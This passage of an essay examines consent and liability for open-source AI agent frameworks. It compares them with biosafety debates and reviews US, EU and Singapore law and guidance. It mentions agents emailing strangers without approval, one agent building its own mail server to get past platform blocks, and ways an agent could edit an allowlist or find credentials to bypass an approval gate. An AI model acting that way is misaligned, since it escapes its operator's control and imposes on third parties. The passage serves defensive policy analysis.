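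They thought safer experiments would often do better. Researchers can study single proteins, use viruses that can't reproduce, or work with seasonal flu strains to which most people have some immunity. The ferret mutations were also an unreliable guide to wild viruses, because the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes. When other scientists put the same mutations into more recent H5N1 strains, the viruses didn't gain the ability to bind to human cells. And surveillance was slow. Most bird flu sequences in one of the main databases were more than eight months old when they became public.

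Supporters of the experiments disputed both halves of the argument. Selgelid (2016) summarises the disagreement over the risk estimates in *Gain-of-Function Research*. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby later estimated that the work would start a pandemic once in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Fouchier started from the same infection data, allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and calculated one pandemic every 33 billion years. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby rejected his figure, and Selgelid adds that even if it was right for Fouchier's laboratory, it wouldn't apply to less careful ones that copied the work.

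The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall replied to the point about ferrets that if results in ferrets reveal little about people, the altered viruses may not be very dangerous to people either. In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), they judged that the pandemic had supported some arguments on each side of the debate.

A harm threshold is hard to apply when competent people can disagree this much about the size of the harm, even with records of laboratory infections to start from.

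### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Selgelid wrote his analysis for the National Institutes of Health during the funding pause, and unlike Lipsitch and Galvani he deals with consent directly. He accepts that imposing a serious risk on people without their agreement is a moral drawback, similar to the loss of liberty under quarantine. But he thinks it would be impossible to get individual consent from everyone an escaped virus might infect. Respect for those people might instead require the consent of communities or a democratic process. He also quotes the microbiologist David Relman, who thought it unethical to endanger so many members of the public "and then consult only scientists".

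Selgelid uses an invented example to explain why he wants the public involved even when experts have good estimates. If a certain experiment is not done, there is a 10% chance that H5N1 will evolve naturally into a strain that kills 100 million people, for an expected loss of 10 million lives. The experiment might lead to better defences, and it lowers the expected loss to 9.66 million. But it also adds a 0.1% chance that a worse strain will get out and kill between 1 and 2.5 billion people. A reviewer who counts only expected deaths would approve the experiment, while a more cautious person might refuse to risk the larger disaster. Science can't settle which of them is right. Selgelid argues that in a democracy the decision should reflect the public's attitude to risk, which may differ from the researchers'.

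His framework grades a study on eight points rather than setting a single threshold. These include how important the question is, how far the benefits outweigh the risks, how fairly both are distributed and whether other countries accept the study. A study can do well on some points and badly on others. He also relaxes Hansson's condition that a risky practice must be fair and benefit everyone exposed, suggesting that imposing a risk becomes more acceptable the closer the practice comes to meeting that condition. This graded approach seems sensible for a funding committee with months to deliberate, but it would be less useful to a hobbyist who wants a quick answer about whether to start an agent.

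### Asking the village

Scientists who release modified mosquitoes have tried to get the communal agreement that Selgelid describes. Target Malaria, an international research consortium, released several thousand genetically modified sterile males in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso, in July 2019. It sought individual consent from householders before catching mosquitoes in their homes. It sought the whole village's agreement for the release, after years of meetings and explanations.

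One reason for the difference is that researchers can skip the home of someone who refuses to let them in, but they can't keep mosquitoes out of one garden while releasing them in the next. If every resident had to agree, one refusal would block the release for the whole village, including neighbours who wanted less malaria. The residents also share any benefits and risks of the release, so they have a reason to decide together. Since sterile males leave no offspring, a village that regrets its decision can expect the released insects to be gone within weeks.

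Communal approval raises the question of which community has to approve. In November 2016, Florida Keys residents voted in a non-binding ballot on a trial of mosquitoes modified by the company Oxitec. A majority across the county supported the trial, but about two-thirds of voters in Key Haven, the planned site, opposed it. Following only the county-wide result would have meant overriding the people who lived closest to the trial. The elected mosquito control board later chose other sites, where releases began in 2021.

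A higher authority can also overrule a community that has said yes. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government ordered Target Malaria to stop all its work in the country, although villagers had agreed to the releases.

Some agent experiments affect an equally well-defined community. The maintainers of an open-source project can decide together whether to admit an agent, and they can remove it later. A wider group's approval could fail to reflect their objections, as the county vote in Florida might have done. Even if most GitHub users approved of agents submitting code, matplotlib's volunteers might not be willing to review it.

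### Amateurs and the laboratory door

American policy on dangerous pathogens works mainly through federal grants, so it has little effect on amateurs who pay for their own equipment. In 2011, amateur groups in Europe and North America drafted their own codes of ethics for do-it-yourself biology, which is done in homes and shared workshops. Both codes call for safety, openness and peaceful purposes. The European code also asks members to listen carefully to people's concerns and answer honestly, but neither code gives neighbours a veto.

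iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer living things, has a firmer rule. Teams may not release their organisms outside the laboratory or put them into people. They must still describe their designs on public websites, so anyone can read about an organism that its makers aren't allowed to let out. The rule doesn't depend on a team's estimate of the danger, or on whether the neighbours would mind. It is much easier to follow than a risk assessment, especially for students, and it protects outsiders without anyone having to ask them.

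A similar rule for agents would let a hobbyist build and publish anything, but run it only on machines and accounts whose users had all agreed. *Agents of Chaos* came close to following this rule. It would greatly restrict ordinary operators, because their agents couldn't write to outsiders who hadn't agreed, such as an accordion repairer. The rule therefore suits competitions and research better than everyday use.

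Amateur and professional biologists are both more tolerant of people who experiment on themselves than of people who put others at risk. Even the Nuremberg Code, which forbids experiments likely to kill or disable, makes a tentative exception for those in which the doctors are also subjects. In 2017 the amateur biologist Josiah Zayner injected himself, in front of an audience, with DNA intended to alter a gene that limits muscle growth. The US Food and Drug Administration responded by warning that it was illegal to sell gene-therapy kits for self-use. Many scientists thought the injection foolish, but it endangered mainly Zayner. They would presumably have reacted very differently if he had infected himself with a contagious virus and then exposed other people on public transport.

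Summer Yue's experiment with her own inbox was only partly self-experimentation of this kind, because the inbox also held other people's messages. An operator who wants to risk only their own affairs needs an account that contains nobody else's messages and can't send messages.

### How far the comparison goes

Nobody can recall an escaped virus, a printed method or a published framework. Biologists responded to this problem by moving the decision earlier. The journals held the H5N1 papers while the board deliberated, and later policies required review before funding. Framework developers face no comparable requirement. The student behind Autark could publish it without a journal or a grant, so nobody had to see it first.

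Biology also treats publishing and experimenting as separate acts, much as releasing an agent is separate from deploying it. The advisory board asked different questions about the H5N1 papers than a safety officer would ask about the laboratory, and iGEM requires teams to publish their work but forbids them to release their engineered organisms. But acting on what has been published is much harder in biology. Someone who reads how to alter a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and considerable skill, while someone who downloads OpenClaw needs only a laptop and an account with a model provider.

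Source code is a form of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects it, while accepting that the government may also consider what the code does. Scientific papers are speech too, and Selgelid thinks that censoring a study needs stronger grounds than refusing to fund it. A government can control a dangerous virus without censoring papers about it, but it can't restrict a framework without restricting its text, because the text is the working program.

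A framework is also a general tool. Few people outside a laboratory have any use for a flu virus that spreads more easily, so the 2026 policy can name that outcome and bar funding for it. But emailing a stranger is normal, so a list of forbidden outcomes for agents would either omit it or prohibit a lot of harmless work.

The largest difference is the size of the harm. Lipsitch and Galvani's 2% estimate was alarming because the outbreak might kill millions, whereas most unwanted contact from agents has taken minutes of somebody's time. National review boards and years of village meetings would be out of proportion for an agent that sends an unwanted thank-you note. The comparison would be much closer if an agent framework gave novices serious help with a biological weapon, but the objection would then be to the danger, not the missing consent.

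Virologists may work without the consent of everyone they endanger because they can't know whom an escaped virus would infect. When biologists single people out, they ask each of them, as Target Malaria did before entering a home in Bana. An agent that looks up Rob Pike's address and emails him has also singled him out, so the exemption for virologists doesn't show that hobbyists can have agents send such emails without consent.

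## Who could be held to a consent rule, and by what means?

A rule against agents emailing people like Pike without asking will protect them only if someone can stop the email or be held responsible for it afterwards. The developer can't know who the recipients will be, and the operator may be anonymous. Model providers and platforms are easier to hold to a rule because they are mostly companies with addresses and legal departments, but neither sees everything an agent does. Legislators have so far concentrated on companies and said much less about people who give software away or use it privately.

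### What a developer can build in

The most useful default would be a check on first contact. The framework keeps a list of addresses that the operator has approved or already corresponds with. When the model requests the email tool, ordinary code compares the recipient with the list and sends the message if the address is there. Otherwise, the code holds the draft and alerts the operator, who approves or rejects it in a window that the model can't operate. In a stricter version, the agent can write only to addresses on the list, and the operator adds people once they have agreed. This enforces the contact rule, at least for email. The first version only ensures that a human decided to take up a stranger's time, which is what Willison asked for.

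OpenClaw's template also requires the operator's approval, but only as a sentence in a text file. The model receives that sentence in the same stream of text as its task, fetched web pages and email, and the program doesn't check whether the output complies. Compaction can erase the instruction, as Yue found, and a hostile email can contradict it. Even a model that obeys 99% of the time would let about three of 300 emails through without approval. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends approval steps that the system enforces, because prompts can be bypassed or "forgotten".

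A gate written in code can also fail if the agent can change or bypass it. An agent with access to the command line could add a name to the list, or find the mail password and send the message without the framework's email tool. IMDA advises operators to put safety controls on a separate layer that the agent can't change, and to give the agent only placeholder credentials. An intermediary program then inserts the real password when it forwards a permitted request. If all of the agent's traffic has to pass through this program, the program can also block sites where the agent might register for free webmail.

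Websites are harder to handle than email because the intermediary has to distinguish reading from posting. It could let the agent fetch pages freely and hold anything the agent submits to a new site. But some search forms also submit data, and an agent can leak information through the address of a page it requests. Few hobbyists will build all this themselves. If a developer built it once and switched it on by default, it would protect strangers from every operator who never looks at the settings.

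Disclosure is easier to automate, because the email tool can add a line saying that an AI wrote the message, regardless of the model's output. The email Pike received carried such a notice and he was furious anyway, so disclosure doesn't replace asking for consent. It still helps recipients decide how much time to give a message.

The framework could also block all messages until the operator enters a name and an address that reaches a human, and then print both under every message. Shambaugh would then have had someone to complain to on the first day. Software can check that the address works, but not that the name is real. Some operators have good reasons to use a pseudonym, and a monitored address would meet most of a recipient's needs without a legal name.

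### Conditions in the licence

A developer might try to impose the consent rule through the licence, by allowing people to run the code only if their agents contact nobody who hasn't agreed. The framework would then no longer be open source by the usual definition. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains this definition, says in its sixth criterion that a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The Free Software Foundation likewise begins its list of four essential freedoms with the freedom to run a program for any purpose. There is a practical reason to reject such restrictions, because programmers build software out of hundreds of other people's components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, hardly anyone could keep track of them all.

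Some AI developers have given up the "open source" label to restrict how people use their work. BigScience, the research collaboration that released the language model BLOOM in 2022, chose a licence that forbids people to spread the model's output without making clear that a machine generated it. An agent framework's licence could similarly require third-party consent. But the copyright holder normally enforces a licence, so someone who received an unwanted email from an agent would depend on a volunteer developer to sue an operator whom neither of them can identify. A new licence also wouldn't affect copies that people already have under the old one.

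A developer has more control through the project's name, because an open licence doesn't have to include the right to use a trademark. In 2006 Debian, a project that distributes a version of Linux, renamed its copy of the Firefox browser because Mozilla wouldn't allow the name on versions with changes it hadn't approved. OpenClaw's foundation could similarly reserve its name for copies that keep a first-contact gate. Anyone could still remove the gate, but they would have to publish the result under another name. This would influence hosting services that want a familiar brand, but it wouldn't stop a hobbyist from editing a private copy.

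### Tracing the operator

The operator is the obvious person to hold responsible for a deployment, but can be hard to find. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward but gave no name. The email host, the code platform, the server company and the model provider may each have identifying records, such as a sign-up address or a payment card. In the United States, someone with a legal claim can sue an unknown defendant and ask the court to order these companies to hand over their records, but a minute of wasted time doesn't give someone a legal claim.

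Ordinary security advice can make operators harder to trace. IMDA tells them to give the agent its own accounts, which protects the operator's passwords and files but removes the operator's name from whatever the agent sends. IMDA tries to make up for this with logs that attribute every action, but warns that OpenClaw by default writes its log to a temporary folder that is emptied when the computer restarts. Even a conscientious operator could therefore lose the log. OpenClaw may also accept instructions from anyone in a shared channel, so people may still dispute whose agent it was even when the log is complete.

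An email host could require operators to verify their identity before they connect an agent, and reveal that identity only to a court. Operators would then know they could be identified, even though recipients wouldn't learn their names. The host would still have to recognise agents, but an agent that uses a normal account through a normal browser looks much like a person.

The model provider knows who pays for the account and receives the text of every request. It can refuse a request, warn the customer or close the account. But a request for a polite email to a programmer doesn't show whether the programmer has agreed to receive it, or whether the framework went on to send it. Each provider sees less when an agent switches between several. One company's model could have searched through Shambaugh's past while another's wrote the article. Frameworks send recent history with each request,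 so the second company might still have seen much of the agent's recent activity, but not that of the weeks before.

Providers could share reports about customers who abuse their models. To do that well, they would have to pool records of private conversations, including messages from people who corresponded with the operators and haven't agreed to that either. If an operator runs a downloaded model at home, providers have no such records to share.

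### Platforms and maintainers

Platforms usually learn of an agent later than the model provider does, but they can see what it did. GitHub can suspend an account or limit how many projects a new account can contact in a day. A maintainer can close the agent's request, block the sender or publish a policy. These defences stopped most of what the agent with $4.75 tried. They didn't stop its email, because the agent set up its own mail server and nobody controls email as a whole.

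Maintainers and site owners also have to keep agents out themselves. A system that depends entirely on their refusals is an opt-out, whereas the contact rule would require operators to ask first. Refusals are more effective if the law supports them, and whether it does was at issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does?

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant. Customers had the Assistant shop for them through their password-protected Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and violated Amazon's terms. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against entering a computer without authorisation,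 and a similar Californian law.

On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. It found that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, whatever its customers had permitted. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes this as a sharp distinction between user consent and platform authorisation. In effect, the district court applied something like the contact rule to computers by requiring an agent to have permission from the system's owner as well as its own user.

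The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, lifted the order on 4 August. It reasoned mainly that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers (Kieran McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent, and that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

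The court therefore decided the appeal on control, meaning whose act it was, rather than on consent. Crocker (2026), in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn't Violate the CFAA*, welcomed the result on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The result also helps people who publish open frameworks, because someone who only puts code on GitHub is even further from accessing anybody's computer than Perplexity, which supplied a finished product.

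Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on Kieran McCarthy's article, is more cautious. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands the case, the brokers ran the software, but RMG continued to help them, for example by routing their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster was less likely to block them. He thinks courts may now look closely at what a supplier does for its users, and may treat the supplier as the one acting if it helps them beyond a limit that nobody has yet defined. A developer who also hosts agents for customers is closer to that limit than the student who released Autark.

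The judges ruled narrowly, without deciding whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law. They noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Goldman sees a dilemma in this. If any website can make unwanted visits unlawful by publishing a condition, people who browse without checking for one risk breaking the law. But Amazon had made its refusal clear, and it is fair to ask why the law shouldn't support it. Courts would face the same dilemma if they had to enforce every project's AI policy.

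The reasoning also fits supervised agents better than unsupervised ones. A customer who tells the Assistant to buy socks intends it to use Amazon. The CFAA's main offences require intentional or knowing access, and an operator whose agent exploits a flaw in a booking site on its own may not have intended that. If the agent is only a tool and its developer accessed nothing, possibly nobody violated the CFAA. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), published the day after the ruling, asks who is liable when an agent running on its own hacks someone, and warns in its headline that the user might be.

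A bill in Congress would weaken large platforms' power to refuse agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, and according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would require covered platforms to admit agents that a consumer has authorised. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that the June draft applied to services with more than 50 million American users a month. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), agents would have to show websites that they had valid authorisation, and the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents. The consent the bill requires is the user's, not a third party's. The bill presumably wouldn't cover a project like matplotlib, which isn't a large platform, but it might cover GitHub.

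### American proposals on liability

Several bills would let people recover money from AI companies. In these bills, "developer" usually means a company that makes an AI model or product, so the developer of an agent is often the model provider.

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to protecting third parties as such. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as federal safety requirements for frontier AI, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. On that description, liability depends on whether the model's action was unintended, not on whether the third party had agreed to it. Sage intended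 its agents to send thank-you notes, so those would probably fall outside the rule. The article about Shambaugh might fall within it if the operator really hadn't ordered it, but his claim would be against the company whose model wrote the article, and that company could argue that the operator's persona file was to blame. The bill is a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

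Other proposals rely more plainly on harm:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Under the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, developers could face claims for defective design or failure to warn. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent.
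- A model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would make a developer that releases model weights strictly liable, meaning liable even if it had been careful, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm over the next five years. End users, deployers and tooling providers would be exempt.

The last of these proposals would probably exempt both OpenClaw's volunteers and the people who run it. None of the proposals was law in early December 2026. Until one passes, an American who wants compensation from an operator has to rely on older law, such as negligence or defamation. Those claims normally require some injury, such as to property or reputation, so they would be little use to someone whose only complaint is that nobody asked for their consent.

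### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a software manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. Anyone injured can claim, including people who never bought or used the product. The claimant must normally show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the damage, though courts may presume either when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

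The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that the person didn't use for work. It doesn't cover lost time or a damaged reputation, and a violation of privacy isn't enough by itself. It is therefore a narrow harm rule. If an agent wiped a stranger's family photographs, the stranger could have a claim. The emails to Pike and the charities couldn't support one, and the article about Shambaugh probably couldn't either.

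It also excludes free and open-source software that somebody develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Autark seems clearly excluded, provided the student doesn't charge for it or collect personal data in return. If a company builds such code into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in the free component, and the volunteers who wrote it are not. A firm that sold an OpenClaw service to Europeans would therefore be liable for defects in the free code. That seems reasonable, since the firm earns money from the service and can insure itself. But when a hobbyist downloads the same code directly, there is no manufacturer to sue.

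The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except for high-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems covered by the disclosure rules in Article 50. Under that article, the provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Disclosure gives people some of the information that valid consent requires, though it isn't consent itself. It isn't clear whether a student who publishes code for others to combine with a model is the provider of an AI system at all. The Act's duties for people who use such systems don't apply to an individual acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Most of the Act may therefore apply to neither the developer of a free framework nor the hobbyist who uses it to run a private agent.

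Where the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, it defines them by the harm they cause, and an unwanted thank-you note falls far short. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* lists death or serious injury, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had been involved in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The paper finds that only harm to property or the environment could plausibly fit that attack.

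The Cyber Resilience Act regulates software security, so it mainly concerns control. Manufacturers of commercial software must design it securely and fix its flaws, with most duties starting in December 2027. Volunteers who publish free software without making money from it are exempt. The act also creates an intermediate category with lighter duties, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain flaws and incidents, but can't be fined. OpenClaw's foundation might qualify. Its duties would be to prevent intruders from taking over people's agents, which would indirectly protect the operators' correspondents. However, an agent that emailed 300 strangers as its operator wished would still count as secure under the act.

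European privacy law treats consent as one of several grounds for using somebody's data. The law exempts purely personal or household activity, so it may not reach a hobbyist whose agent summarises their own inbox. But in 2003 the EU's highest court decided that this exemption didn't cover a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page. An operator in Europe whose agent published what it had found out about a named maintainer would probably be in the same position.

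### An email law that does require consent

A consent rule for contacting strangers already exists in advertising. Since 2002, EU law has required senders to get an individual's consent before sending marketing by email, with an exception for a company writing to its own customers about similar products. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 instead lets a business send the first advertisement without asking, but requires it to include a postal address and a way to opt out, and to stop when asked.

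Both laws put the main duty on whoever sends or arranges the message, not on the people who wrote the mail software. Lawmakers didn't have to ban or license email programs to require consent. The European rule also shows that a consent requirement can be workable when it covers a defined kind of contact. The rule hasn't ended spam, largely because the worst senders hide or operate from other countries, and anonymous agent operators could do the same.

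Most of the known agent emails fall outside these laws because they weren't sent to sell anything. A legislature could extend the European rule to any unsolicited message that an agent sends without a person's review. This would cover the notes to Pike and van Rossum and the appeals to charities, but not an enquiry to an accordion repairer that the operator had approved. Enforcers would still need a way to tell which messages a person had reviewed, since an operator could claim to have read all 300 messages.

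### Singapore's advice

IMDA's guidance, published on 14 May 2026, is the most specific official document about OpenClaw among those discussed here. It is voluntary and is meant for people and companies that use the software. By late April, a public database had listed over 400 security flaws in OpenClaw, more than 100 of them rated high and over 10 critical. IMDA advises against using the open-source version for critical systems, financial transactions or sensitive personal data, and recommends several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. It also advises operators not to leave an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially one that can run commands or use accounts.

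IMDA's advice is organised around control. It wants people to approve actions that are irreversible or high-stakes, such as sending external communications on behalf of an organisation, and it tells operators to test the approval step before relying on it. If an operator asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", for instance, the agent should stop, show what it plans to delete and wait for approval. Operators who followed this advice would have far fewer accidents affecting third parties, but IMDA doesn't suggest asking those third parties for consent.

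### Would duties on developers end useful open work?

The strongest worry about holding developers to a consent rule is that only large companies could comply. Compliance has fixed costs, such as legal advice, testing and insurance. If these came to $50,000 for a framework, a company with ten million customers would pay half a cent per customer, while a 14-year-old with no income couldn't pay and would sensibly not publish. The 933 people who contributed to OpenClaw 2.0 would also have to wonder whether a small correction made them responsible for what strangers' agents do. If volunteers withdrew, people who wanted an agent would get one from a handful of firms whose code outsiders can't inspect and whose agents could also send unwanted email.

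Open-source foundations objected that the first draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would burden projects with no revenue. The final text exempted non-commercial work and added the category of steward. The Act shows that a law can treat a foundation, a firm and a student differently. It doesn't prove that the heavier rules would have destroyed open development, since nobody tried them.

Supporters of a consent rule can reply that its main duties belong with operators. An operator knows the agent's goal, can see whom it plans to write to, and can ask those people or leave them out. Reading ten drafts takes little time, and an operator who finds 300 too many to read can send fewer. A student could publish Autark without answering for every later use of it, much as the author of a mail program doesn't answer for spam. The advertising laws already assign duties this way, and the Ninth Circuit's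 reasoning supports this approach.

The reply is much weaker when nobody can identify the operator or the operator has no money. Strangers then depend heavily on the developer's defaults for protection. But a first-contact gate might take a developer a few days to write, which is a much smaller demand than guaranteeing how thousands of agents will behave.

Lawmakers could encourage such defaults without threatening volunteers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) contrasts ordinary liability, which deters harm and compensates victims, with immunity in exchange for precautions such as outside audits and openness about practices. Most hobby projects could not afford an audit, but they could afford a working gate, automatic disclosure and a clear warning. Developers who shipped these could be immune from claims over what operators did after removing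 them. Commercial hosts, which have revenue and run the agents on their own machines, could face fuller duties.

The protection would also have to cover people who publish improvements to someone else's framework. Otherwise, a volunteer who fixed a fault in the gate might take on more legal risk than one who left it broken.
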